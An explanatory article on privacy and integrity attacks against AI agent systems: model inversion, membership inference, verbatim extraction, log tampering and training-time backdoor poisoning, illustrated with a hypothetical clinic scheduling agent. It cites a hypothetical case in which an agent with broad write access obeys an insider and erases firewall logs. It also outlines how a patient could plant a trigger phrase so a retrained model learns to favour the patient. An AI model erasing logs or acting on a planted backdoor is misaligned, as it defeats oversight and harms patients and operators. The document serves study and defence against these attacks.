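# Data Leakage, Tampering and Poisoning in AI Agent Systems: Model Inversion, Log Privacy and Training-Time Backdoors

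## Where an agent system keeps data, and what leakage, tampering and poisoning mean

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent moving a patient's appointment may look up a record, compare it with a calendar, write to the patient and check that the message was sent. This work needs data, much of it private, and creates further records. Three things can go wrong with this data. Leakage means that it reaches someone who should not have it. Tampering means that someone alters or deletes it after it is recorded. Poisoning means that someone slips chosen examples into the text the model learns from, which changes how the model behaves.

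When language models only answered questions, an operator could protect privacy by filtering the answers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) argues that this is not enough for agents, because private details pass through database queries, retrieved rows, messages to tools and stored notes before the agent answers.

A hypothetical clinic runs an agent that schedules appointments. Patients write to the agent in ordinary language, and it searches the calendar and the patient records, proposes a time and sends a confirmation. The clinic's two engineers built it by training a general-purpose model further on several years of patient correspondence, so that it would learn how patients ask for things and how receptionists reply. A record of every run goes to an outside monitoring company, whose software helps the engineers find faults. Twice a year, the engineers select some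 of these records and train the model further on them.

### From the training corpus to the runtime log

The oldest data in the system is the training corpus, the text from which the general-purpose model first learned. Developers gather much of it from the public internet, and there is too much for them to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for a model with 520 billion parameters. Text on that scale includes names, addresses and private medical details that people posted about themselves or about others.

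Training uses next-token prediction on the corpus to set the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the finished model. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error is −log p, which is zero at p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training program shifts the weights slightly to reduce this error, and repeats this across the corpus. Knowing some grammar makes the next token easier to predict, and so does knowing which telephone number follows a certain surname, so training reinforces both. The weights hold private data only as raised probabilities, not as a list of documents, and how much of it can be extracted has to be measured by experiment.

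Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It often begins with the same next-token objective, and later stages may reward the kinds of answer that people preferred. For privacy, the important difference is the source of the text. Pre-training, the first large round, draws heavily on public material, while the clinic's fine-tuning set consists of letters containing symptoms and dates of birth that no outsider has seen.

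In the clinic's agent, the weights stay fixed between training rounds. Everything particular to the task enters through the context window, which is the text the model can use at a given moment. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the patient's message, the calendar rows that a search returned, and the agent's own notes from the previous step. The window might hold one patient's account of bleeding after an operation alongside the names of three other people with appointments that morning. It empties when the run ends, but copies of its contents may survive.

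An agent's long-term memory is a store, separate from the weights, to which the agent writes selected facts and from which it retrieves them in later sessions. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found that they kept health, financial and family details that users had not explicitly intended them to keep. In the audit, ChatGPT's storage rate for personal attributes was 80.7 per cent in this ordinary condition and only slightly higher, at 84.3 per cent, in an adversarial one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists contamination between different users' memories as a separate risk.

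Tools connect the agent to other systems, such as a database, a calendar or a mail server. Both those systems and the traffic to and from them can contain private data. Lahjouji and Colaco count the arguments an agent sends, the responses it gets and the side effects it causes as sensitive. For databases, they also include the schema, meaning the names of tables and columns and the relations between them. An outsider who sees a column named "HIV status" in a clinic's database learns that the clinic records this information, even without seeing any rows.

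The last store is the runtime log, or trace, which records a run from the first prompt through the tool calls to the final answer. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work into a loop of eight stages (perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation, reflection) and names three components that persist outside the loop: memory, the interface to tools and, where several agents cooperate, the channel between them. The log belongs with these three, though it is easy to overlook because an agent can do its job without one. A full trace contains copies of data from nearly all the other stores. If a tool returns a phone number and the agent rightly leaves it out of its reply, the number is still in the trace. As Lahjouji and Colaco point out, an adversary with access to the logging system can therefore read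 private data that never appears in the final answer.

### What the three words mean

Leakage is private data reaching a person or system that should not have it. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, similarly describes the risk as an unintended flow of information from protected parties to unauthorised observers, whether the information comes from training data, user queries or memory. Leakage does not require an attacker. If the clinic's agent writes a diagnosis into a trace, and a technician at the monitoring company opens it with no right to see it, that is a leak, even though every component worked as designed. The older term in computer security is a failure of confidentiality. NIST defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access to information and on its disclosure. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend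 to say "privacy" instead, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the word then covers even the theft of a model's weights, which need not involve any individual's data.

Statisticians and machine-learning engineers also use "data leakage" to mean a testing flaw in which training uses information from the test set, or information that would not yet exist at the time of prediction. Suppose a developer has several X-rays of each patient and splits the images at random into a training set and a test set. The model can then score well partly by recognising patients, without having learned much about disease. This inflates the test score even if nobody unauthorised sees the images.

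Tampering is altering or deleting data after its creation, such as removing an entry from a log or changing a recorded time from 14:02 to 13:58. It violates the data's integrity. The plainest of NIST's several definitions of integrity is that nobody has altered the data without authority since its creation, transmission or storage. NIST defines *tampering* much more broadly than everyday usage does, as any intentional but unauthorised act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. Much poisoning is also tampering under this definition, and *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) groups poisoning with tampering in the supply chain, as compromises of model and data integrity.

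Tampering and poisoning are still worth distinguishing because different checks catch them. Poisoning is putting chosen examples into training data to change what the model learns. The attacker doesn't have to alter existing data, and can instead publish a web page or send the clinic a letter and wait for someone to collect it. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes, can expose a doctored log entry, but the poisoned letter will pass the same check because it is exactly as its author wrote it. Poisoning violates the model's integrity. Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" to mean that an attacker forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that suit the attacker. A backdoor is a hidden violation of this kind, a learned behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input appears. The same taxonomy also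 lists backdoor poisoning among the routes to a privacy compromise, so poisoning isn't only an integrity problem.

Writers use "poisoning" in different ways. Lahjouji and Colaco, like many writers on agents, call it memory poisoning when an attacker plants content in an agent's long-term memory, whereas Vassilev and colleagues limit poisoning attacks to the training stage. The distinction matters in practice because an operator who finds a false entry in memory can delete it, but deleting a poisoned example from the training set after training doesn't change the model's weights.

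### Four attackers

How much harm an attacker can do depends on what they can reach. The weakest attacker can only send the model messages and read its replies, as any patient of the clinic can. Security researchers call this black-box access. Some services return only text, while others also return the probability of each token, which gives an attacker far more to measure. Although this is the weakest kind of access, Shahriar and colleagues found in a survey of 274 papers that most attacks on agents succeed with black-box access alone.

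Someone with white-box access has the model's weights and can run it on their own machine. They can compute the probability of any sentence and inspect the model's internal calculations, with no limit on attempts and nobody watching. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for download, but an attacker would have to steal the clinic's fine-tuned version or find a copy that someone carelessly uploaded. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box access is a strong assumption, and justify it as a test against the worst case.

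Their list of attacker capabilities does not include reading or altering the logs, because they leave attacks on the platform around a model to ordinary cybersecurity. With agents, access to the logs matters a good deal. An employee of the monitoring company may have it as part of the job, and an intruder with a stolen password has the same access. Someone with read access can leak a record but needs separate write permission to falsify it. The agent itself may also alter the logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, includes a hypothetical case in which a company gives a software-update agent broad write access to its file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

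The remaining attacker contributes training data, usually a small part of the whole. Dataset publishers may distribute lists of web addresses rather than the pages themselves, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) identifies user feedback and data reused for retraining as other openings for poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, but they record cases. Users corrupted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, in less than 24 hours. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others fed near-copies of a piece of ransomware to the VirusTotal malware service until it misclassified the original. All three systems kept learning from the data they received after release. None was a language-model agent like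 today's, but a clinic that retrains on its own traces recreates the condition that made them vulnerable.

### The three failures in the clinic

Leakage could start when a stranger types the opening of a typical patient letter and the model continues it with a real patient's text from the fine-tuning set. Model inversion, which means using a model's outputs or internals to reconstruct private inputs or their attributes, threatens the same letters. Accidental exposure by the operator is probably easier to overlook. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes among an agent's points of exposure the sensitive prompts that an operator inadvertently logs, sends to third parties or retains through fine-tuning. At the clinic, a patient might mention a miscarriage while asking for a later appointment. The agent's trace records the sentence, the trace goes to the monitoring company, and six months later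 the engineers train the model on it.

The obvious target for tampering is the store of traces. Suppose the agent cancels a biopsy by mistake and the patient complains. Anyone at the clinic or the monitoring company who can edit the traces can remove the step where the error occurred or make it look as though the patient had asked for the cancellation. Because the engineers retrain on some of these records, an edited trace may go into the next training set, so tampering with traces can also be a way of poisoning the model.

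A poisoner may not need access to the store. A patient could send dozens of polite messages that all contain the same odd phrase, each worded so that the agent moves the sender up the queue. If those runs look successful and the engineers select enough of them for training, the next version may learn to connect the phrase with priority. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, describes a gap between insertion and activation as a recurring property of such attacks. In this example, the gap could last half a year. A backdoor attacker must control both some of the training data and the later input that triggers the behaviour, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, and here the patient writes both.

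## Model inversion: reconstructing private inputs from a model's outputs

In a model inversion attack, the attacker starts from a trained model's output or internal values and works back to an input that could have produced them. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), defines the attack as combining a trained model with prior knowledge to recover training data, or sensitive characteristics that the model represents. The attack depends heavily on this prior knowledge. The survey treats inversion without any as a limiting case, and even the pioneering attackers usually had some, such as the harmless fields of a patient's record or the name of the person whose face they wanted to reconstruct.

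Several neighbouring attacks also get private information out of a model or its training process, and the literature is careless with their names.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | The model, plus an output or a class label | An approximate input, or a private attribute of one |
| Attribute inference | The model, plus a record with one field missing | A guess at the missing field |
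| Membership inference | The model, plus a complete record | A verdict on whether the record was in the training data |
| Extraction | The model, often plus the opening of a text | A training sequence, word for word |
| Model stealing | The ability to query the model | A working imitation of the model |
| Gradient inversion | The updates that participants share while training a model jointly | The inputs behind those updates |
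| Prompt inversion | Outputs or hidden states from one use of the model | The text in the model's context window at that moment |

The confusion over terms is worst between model inversion and attribute inference. *SoK* (2022), which restates privacy attacks as formal games, notes that attribute inference was first formally defined under the name "model inversion". In its own definitions, attribute inference threatens the privacy of people in the training set, while model inversion threatens that of the whole population they came from. The definition in Zhou and colleagues' survey is broad enough to cover both.

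Membership inference determines whether a record the attacker already has was in a model's training set. If everyone in that set had the same disease, this reveals a person's diagnosis. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) built imitation models on data whose membership they knew, then trained a classifier to recognise how a model's outputs differ between records inside and outside its training set. They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 retail records. Its median accuracy was 94 per cent against Google's models and 74 per cent against Amazon's. Inversion cannot determine membership because, as Shokri and colleagues observe, it works in the same way on records inside and outside the training set. This raises a problem for the earliest inversion result.

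### A patient's genes from a warfarin dose

Warfarin is a drug that stops blood from clotting. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, but the right dose may differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Medical researchers have therefore produced formulas that predict a patient's dose from age, height, weight, other medicines and genotype. They often publish the formula and keep the patients' records private.

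Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, examined whether a warfarin dosing formula reveals the patient records it was fitted to. They fitted a linear regression to 2,644 patients from an international dataset and held back another 853 for comparison. The dataset was public in de-identified form and stood in for a private one. They assumed an attacker who wants to learn a target's genotype and has the model, the target's stable warfarin dose, some of the target's background, the published frequency of each attribute in the data, and a figure for the model's typical error.

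The attack is an application of Bayes' rule. The probability of a hidden attribute, given what the attacker has observed, is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the observation:

P(genotype | dose) ∝ P(genotype) × P(dose | genotype)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three VKORC1 genotypes G/G, A/G and A/A have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the target's dose has a likelihood of 0.1 under the first, 0.2 under the second and 0.6 under the third. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.05, 0.06 and 0.12, which add up to 0.23. Dividing each product by that total gives probabilities of about 0.22, 0.26 and 0.52. Knowing the dose therefore changes the attacker's best guess from G/G, the most common genotype, to A/A, the rarest. Even a successful attack of this kind improves the guess but seldom makes it certain, and here the attacker will still be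 wrong nearly half the time.

In practice nobody hands the attacker those likelihoods, and this is where the model comes in. The attacker lists every complete patient record that agrees with the known facts, trying each possible value for whatever is missing, and runs each record through the model to get a predicted dose. Each candidate genotype g then receives the score

score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_d(x_d)

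where the sum runs over the candidate records x that contain g. The term π(y, f(x)) is the probability that the true dose is y when the model predicts f(x), which the attacker gets from the bell curve of the model's errors. Each p is the frequency of one attribute value. The highest score wins. Multiplying the frequencies treats the attributes as independent, because the attacker knows only how common each is separately. That is a strong assumption (tall people tend to weigh more), and Fredrikson and colleagues concede that the attack may do badly on populations where the separate frequencies say little about the combinations.

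Guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype for every patient was right 36 per cent of the time. The attack was right up to 58 per cent of the time, about 5 points less than a regression model built specifically to predict that genotype. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which 75 per cent of patients had. The purpose-built model did no better, so the cause was probably the weak linear relationship between CYP2C9 and the other data rather than a fault in the attack.

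### Did the model leak its patients' data?

Fredrikson and colleagues present the VKORC1 result as a privacy risk of releasing the model. Spelled out, the argument that the model leaked its patients' data goes like this:

1. The training data contained the patients' genotypes, which would ordinarily be private.
2. An outsider with the model, a patient's dose and some background can guess the patient's genotype much more often than an outsider without the model.
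3. If a model lets an outsider learn a private fact about someone in its training data, it has leaked that person's data.
4. Therefore the warfarin model leaked its patients' data.

The second premise is an experimental result. The third is the weak one, and Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, disputed it in a 2016 essay that Shokri and colleagues draw on. The link between VKORC1 and warfarin dose is a biological fact that also holds for a patient who never enrolled in the study. An attacker who knows her dose can guess her genotype in the same way, but the model cannot have leaked her record, because it never had it. If she had enrolled, hers would have been one of 2,644 records, and the formula would have been almost the same. So a good guess about a person is not, by itself, evidence that the model leaked that person's data.

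*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) makes the same case with a simpler example. Medical studies established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old Mr S smokes can infer that he has a raised risk, even though the studies were done before he was born. Calling this a violation of his privacy would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". The paper responded to a complaint that census data released under differential privacy still allowed accurate predictions of voters' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses. Shokri and colleagues add that no useful model could meet the stricter standard that applying a model to a person must reveal nothing new about them.

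Fredrikson's team had already run a test that bears on McSherry's objection. If the model leaks its training patients' records, the attack should work better on them than on the 853 patients held out of training. VKORC1 guesses were 3 per cent more accurate for the training patients, and CYP2C9 guesses were 1.5 per cent more accurate. (The paper's introduction gives 4 per cent.) The gap persisted when the team redrew the split between training and held-out patients 100 times, so it did not depend on one particular split. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) later defined leakage about training data as this difference, the attacker's accuracy on training records minus the accuracy on other records. On that measure, the warfarin model leaked about 3 points. The attack beat guessing by 22 points, and roughly 19 of those would also have been available against patients outside the training data, so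 McSherry's objection accounts for most of the result but not all of it.

Later attacks have done little better under the same scrutiny. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared published black-box attacks with imputation, the ordinary statistical practice of filling in a missing value from the other fields, done without access to the target model. Imputation beat three of the attacks on census and Texas hospital data. Always guessing the most common value also beat them in three of four settings.

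Yet Jayaraman and Evans argue that inference from population statistics can be harmful. It adds no risk if everyone already has the statistics, but they are often confidential, and then the model discloses them. To measure this, they had an attacker pick the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic, and varied how many similar records the attacker could learn from. With 5,000 records, imputation was correct for about 62 per cent of those picked, and a white-box attack for about 64 per cent. Access to the model helped more when the attacker had only 50 records, with imputation correct for 24 per cent and the white-box attack for 50 per cent.

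They then removed the most exposed patients from the training data and retrained the model. Of about 39 such patients in the hospital data, 23 on average were still exposed, and 11 others became exposed. Withholding a record does not reliably protect a patient from this kind of inference, because the model learns the pattern from other patients' records.

Warfarin supports McSherry's argument better than the clinic with the scheduling agent does, because the genetics of the dose were already in the medical literature. Suppose the clinic's letters show that patients who ask for very early appointments on consecutive days are usually having fertility treatment. Outsiders may not know this, and a model fine-tuned on the letters could reveal it. If a woman's employer then infers that she is having fertility treatment, she has a real complaint against the clinic, even if none of her own letters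 were in the training set. However, deleting her letters would not remedy the harm.

### Searching for a face

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended model inversion beyond inferring a single missing field. One target was a face-recognition model, which takes a photograph and returns a probability for each person it can identify. The attacker knows a person's name and tries to reconstruct an image of their face.

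Listing every candidate input, as in the warfarin attack, is hopeless here. A colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. The attacker uses gradient search instead, which is the procedure of training with the roles exchanged. In training, the images stay fixed while the program adjusts the weights. In inversion, the weights stay fixed while the attacker adjusts the image. Starting from a blank or random picture, the attacker calculates how the probability of the target's name would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. This list of slopes is the gradient. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the probability and repeats the process until the model is nearly certain. In symbols, the search looks for the image x that minimises

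−log P(target | x) + λR(x)

The first term is the same error that training reduces. R(x) penalises unnatural-looking images, such as those with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some penalty is necessary because many different images produce the same output. The 2015 attack cleaned up the picture with denoising and sharpening. Calculating the gradient directly requires white-box access. An attacker who can only query the model has to estimate the gradient or find the boundary between labels by trial and error, and both methods take many more queries.

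Shokri and colleagues describe the reconstructed picture as an average of the features that characterise a class, not a photograph from the training set. They say the 2015 result was recognisable only because each class in a face-recognition model consists of one person's photographs. To show this, they inverted a model that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. None of the ten results was recognisable, and the best, the truck, vaguely resembled the average of all the trucks. By the same reasoning, inverting a model that separates healthy lungs from diseased ones would produce a blur of many patients' X-rays and identify none of the patients.

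McSherry's objection is weaker against the face attack than against the warfarin attack. A stranger who is not in the training data has no output label, so the attacker has nothing to invert. Any likeness the attacker obtains must come from photographs of the target, the attacker's prior knowledge, or both.

Pixel search works poorly on the deep networks that came into use later. It tends to end at an image that scores highly but looks meaningless to a person, because thousands of tiny, scattered changes raise the score more easily than drawing a face does. Later attackers search inside a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers, w, into a realistic picture, G(w). They train it on public photographs, so they need no private ones, and then look for the w that makes the target model most confident that G(w) shows the target person. Every candidate looks like a face, and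 the attacker has far fewer numbers to adjust. Zhou and colleagues also describe attackers who train a decoder to convert outputs straight into images, which takes more work at the start but then reconstructs each image in one step.

The generative model also makes failure harder to notice, because a failed search inside a face generator produces a convincing portrait of the wrong person, while a failed pixel search produces obvious noise.

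### How often is it the right face?

Researchers report success rates above 90 per cent for recent attacks. They usually count a reconstruction as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, also assigns it to the target. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that this second classifier often makes the same mistake as the attacked model. They used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model from Google, to check whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs of the target.

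In one set-up, an attack called PPA was run against a standard image network, and 91 per cent of its reconstructions counted as successes under the usual scoring. Gemini found the right person in 28 per cent. Of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected, 90 per cent had counted as successes under the usual scoring. This false-positive rate ranged from 41 to 99 per cent across the set-ups that Ho and colleagues tabulate. It differs from the share of claimed successes that were false, which works out at about 71 per cent in the PPA example.

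A control experiment by Ho and colleagues suggests why the second classifier accepts failed reconstructions. They attached a target's name at random to each of a set of photographs of real strangers. The classifier assigned fewer than 1 per cent of these photographs to the named target, compared with between 74 and 98 per cent of the failed reconstructions. Since the classifier rarely misidentifies an ordinary stranger as the target, the search must be adding something that causes the error. Ho and colleagues identify this as an adversarial feature, a pattern that raises a classifier's score without making the image look more like the target to a person. Such patterns often carry over between networks that learned the same task from the same data.

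The inflated scores can also rank models in the wrong order. A network called MaxViT was about 12 points safer against PPA than the standard one by the usual measure, but about 2 points more exposed in Gemini's evaluation. Choosing it for privacy would therefore not have helped a developer.

Gemini's scoring is imperfect. On real photographs, it recognised 94 per cent of matching pairs and rejected 96 per cent of mismatched ones. Errors of that size cannot explain a fall from 91 to 28 per cent, but they do matter for the lowest results. One attack, which used a generator trained on faces from works of art, scored 72 per cent by the usual method and under 2 per cent by Gemini's. The lower score is below Gemini's 4 per cent false-match rate, so it is hard to distinguish from complete failure. With a generator trained on ordinary photographs, the same attack reached 34 per cent.

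With well-matched public data, face inversion can still often produce a recognisable likeness of someone in the training set, but it does not recover any particular photograph of that person. In the best set-up, Gemini found the right person in almost 80 per cent of reconstructions. The attacker's public photographs in that set-up came from the same celebrity collection as the private ones. When they came from a different source, the figure for the same attack and network dropped to 55 per cent.

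### Recovering a live prompt

Unlike the attacks described so far, which target data that shaped the model's weights, prompt inversion targets the text in a language model's context window, which leaves the weights unchanged. Each next-token probability depends on everything in the window, so someone who can read the outputs has evidence about the text they cannot see. The warfarin rule applies again, with the hidden prompt in place of the genotype. A prompt is a good candidate if it is plausible before seeing the output and would make that output likely.

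An attacker can reconstruct inputs more directly from hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. A system that runs the first part of a model on a phone and the rest on a server may send hidden states from one to the other. Many search tools also store an embedding, a related list of numbers, for each document so that they can find texts with similar meanings. Zhou and colleagues classify access to such representations as a separate kind of attacker interface, alongside confidence scores and bare labels. To exploit it, the attacker runs many harmless texts through the same model, records the numbers that each one produces, and trains a decoder to turn numbers back into text. The attacker can then apply the decoder to numbers that came from someone else's message.

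At the clinic, this could expose the letter that a patient sent this morning, or another patient's appointment that was in the context window at the time, but not the years of correspondence in the fine-tuning set. Keeping a letter out of the training data gives no protection against prompt inversion, since the attack would work just as well on a model trained only on public text. The clinic can protect against it by controlling who can read the token probabilities, hidden states and embeddings, and by limiting how long it keeps them.

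## Extraction: recovering memorised training text from language models

Attackers recover training data from the models behind agents mostly by extraction, which means getting the model to output a training text word for word. This is possible because a language model outputs text, the same kind of data it learned to predict. A face-recognition model outputs only names and probabilities, so an attacker who inverts one has to search for an image. If the clinic's language model has memorised a patient's letter, the attacker may need only the right opening words to extract it.

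In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only black-box queries. They later found that larger models memorise more, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to emit training text, although chatbots had seemed safer because their further training teaches them to answer a message rather than continue it. Nasr and colleagues could not see OpenAI's corpus, so they counted an output only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a stand-in collection of likely training data, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

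### Generation probability and the standard test

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it produces a whole continuation y after a prompt p is a product:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(y_L | p, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

The generation probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token in turn, so it falls quickly with length. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.99 will produce a particular 50-token passage 61 per cent of the time. At 0.9 per token, this falls to about 0.5 per cent, and at 0.5 to less than one in a million billion.

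A model has memorised a training sequence when it gives that sequence a higher probability than general predictability explains. High probability alone is not enough to show memorisation, because any competent model will complete "I look forward to hearing" with "from you", whichever letters it was trained on. Memorisation also does not guarantee extraction, because a passage can be far more probable than expected and still almost never appear in the model's output.

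In the standard test, the tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, prompts the model with the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 (about 38 words) exactly. The tester usually makes the model choose its most probable token at every step, so that each passage gives a single, repeatable result. The clinic's engineers could run this test on every letter in the fine-tuning set to learn how much the model reveals to someone who already has part of a letter. A relative might plausibly have part of one, but a stranger is less likely to.

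The standard yes-or-no test for extraction can miss memorised text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 1 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, fails this test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby* because its most probable continuation differs slightly from the book. With ordinary random sampling, however, the model produces the exact passage with probability 0.1431, or about one time in seven. Anyone who has the weights and the passage can calculate this number without sampling, by running the model once over the text and multiplying the token probabilities.

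The same team also counted near matches. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus, 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia passages had a probability of at least 0.001 of being generated exactly. The figure rose to 2.57 per cent when small deviations were allowed. The larger figure is the relevant one for a patient's letter, because a copy with a misplaced comma still exposes the patient. This does not hold for a phone number, because a number with one wrong digit may belong to somebody else.

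### How many tries an attacker needs

An attacker who fails once can ask again. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, then all n tries fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 0.001, an attacker who makes a thousand tries has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A 90 per cent chance requires about 2,300 tries, or about 2.3/q in general when q is small. The *Gatsby* passage would require 15 tries.

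A script can send 2,300 queries in an afternoon, so a passage that turns up once in a thousand answers is not safe. But the formula doesn't account for the difficulty of recognising the successful try. A tester who has the original can spot it immediately, whereas an attacker without it has to work out which of 2,300 plausible letters is real, perhaps by ranking them with membership inference.

### When does reproducing a text prove memorisation?

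If the clinic's model outputs a sentence that also appears in a patient's letter, it may have memorised the letter, or the sentence may be easy to predict. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such an output proves.

Researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete exactly from the first. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, could do this for 151,598 passages. They deleted all of these from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted passages.

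The team looked up a random handful of these passages and found that the filter had missed a near-duplicate of each. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1 per cent, and the remaining completions were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which the model had creatively composed the missing text. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on garbled copies of a recent article. None of the copies shared a long run of tokens with the original, but the models still learned to complete it. Liu and colleagues conclude that shared runs of tokens are a poor way to define what was in the training data. They also distinguish completing a text from extracting it, because extraction requires proof that the text was in the training data.

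In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) read this work as an argument that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, and they reject that argument. They count a near-duplicate of a training text as a training text because the model has seen its content. This is surely right for privacy. If the clinic deletes a patient's letter but keeps the receptionist's reply, which quotes it, the model still learns from the letter. The two teams also disagree less than they seem to, since Liu and colleagues themselves found the near-duplicates.

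The reply does not cover Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having memorised anything. For such cases, Cooper and colleagues propose a matched comparison with text the model has not seen, and they illustrate the need for it with a deliberately silly example. They asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it repeated 70.1 per cent of them exactly. It also repeated 70.6 per cent of 3,000 passages it had never seen. The model was copying from the prompt, so its success with training text was not evidence of memorisation.

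In a matched comparison, the tester gathers control texts that resemble the candidate in source, format and length but that the model cannot have seen, usually because they are newer than its training data. The tester measures the generation probability of the candidate and of every control in the same way, and claims memorisation only if the candidate scores above a threshold. With N controls and a chosen false-positive rate α, the threshold is the Kth-highest control score, where

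K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 controls and a 5 per cent error rate, K is 5, so the candidate has to beat the fifth-highest control. The reasoning is short. If the candidate were just another unseen text of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 texts, and it would land in the top five only 5 per cent of the time.

The clinic could run this test easily, using letters that arrive after fine-tuning as controls. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to each letter separately, so testing 1,000 unseen letters would produce about 50 false alarms. The controls also have to be similar to the letters used in fine-tuning. If the newer letters were chattier and harder to predict, the threshold would be too low and the test would find memorisation where there was none. A different prompt might still extract a letter that falls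 below the threshold.

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after the corpus closed. Given a 50-token prompt, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false-positive rate, measured on the later passages, was 1.84 per cent, so the same procedure would produce about 24 per cent as many apparent extractions from unseen text. A researcher who tested only training text would have counted all the apparent extractions as memorisation. With 50-token targets the two rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the only false positive was text that the model had in fact been trained on.

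Short targets therefore produce more matches but weaker evidence of memorisation. The team scored passages by their exact probabilities and, allowing a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, could establish memorisation for 2.64 per cent of the 50-token targets but only 1.06 per cent of the 10-token targets.

### Memorised text that nobody could sample

The same comparison works for a single book, though without a certified error rate. Cooper and colleagues paired books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, with books that the same authors published after its training ended. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". They removed quotations from older works from each control book and used the most probable remaining passage as the threshold.

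The thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and effectively nothing of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The team therefore reserves the term "extractable memorisation" for text that meets this standard and will almost certainly appear within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies.

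The other 56 per cent are not necessarily safe, because each probability depends on the prompt and the sampling method. Someone with white-box access can search systematically for probable continuations instead of sampling at random. Cooper and colleagues cite a search that recovers some low-probability passages with about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

### Whole books from production models

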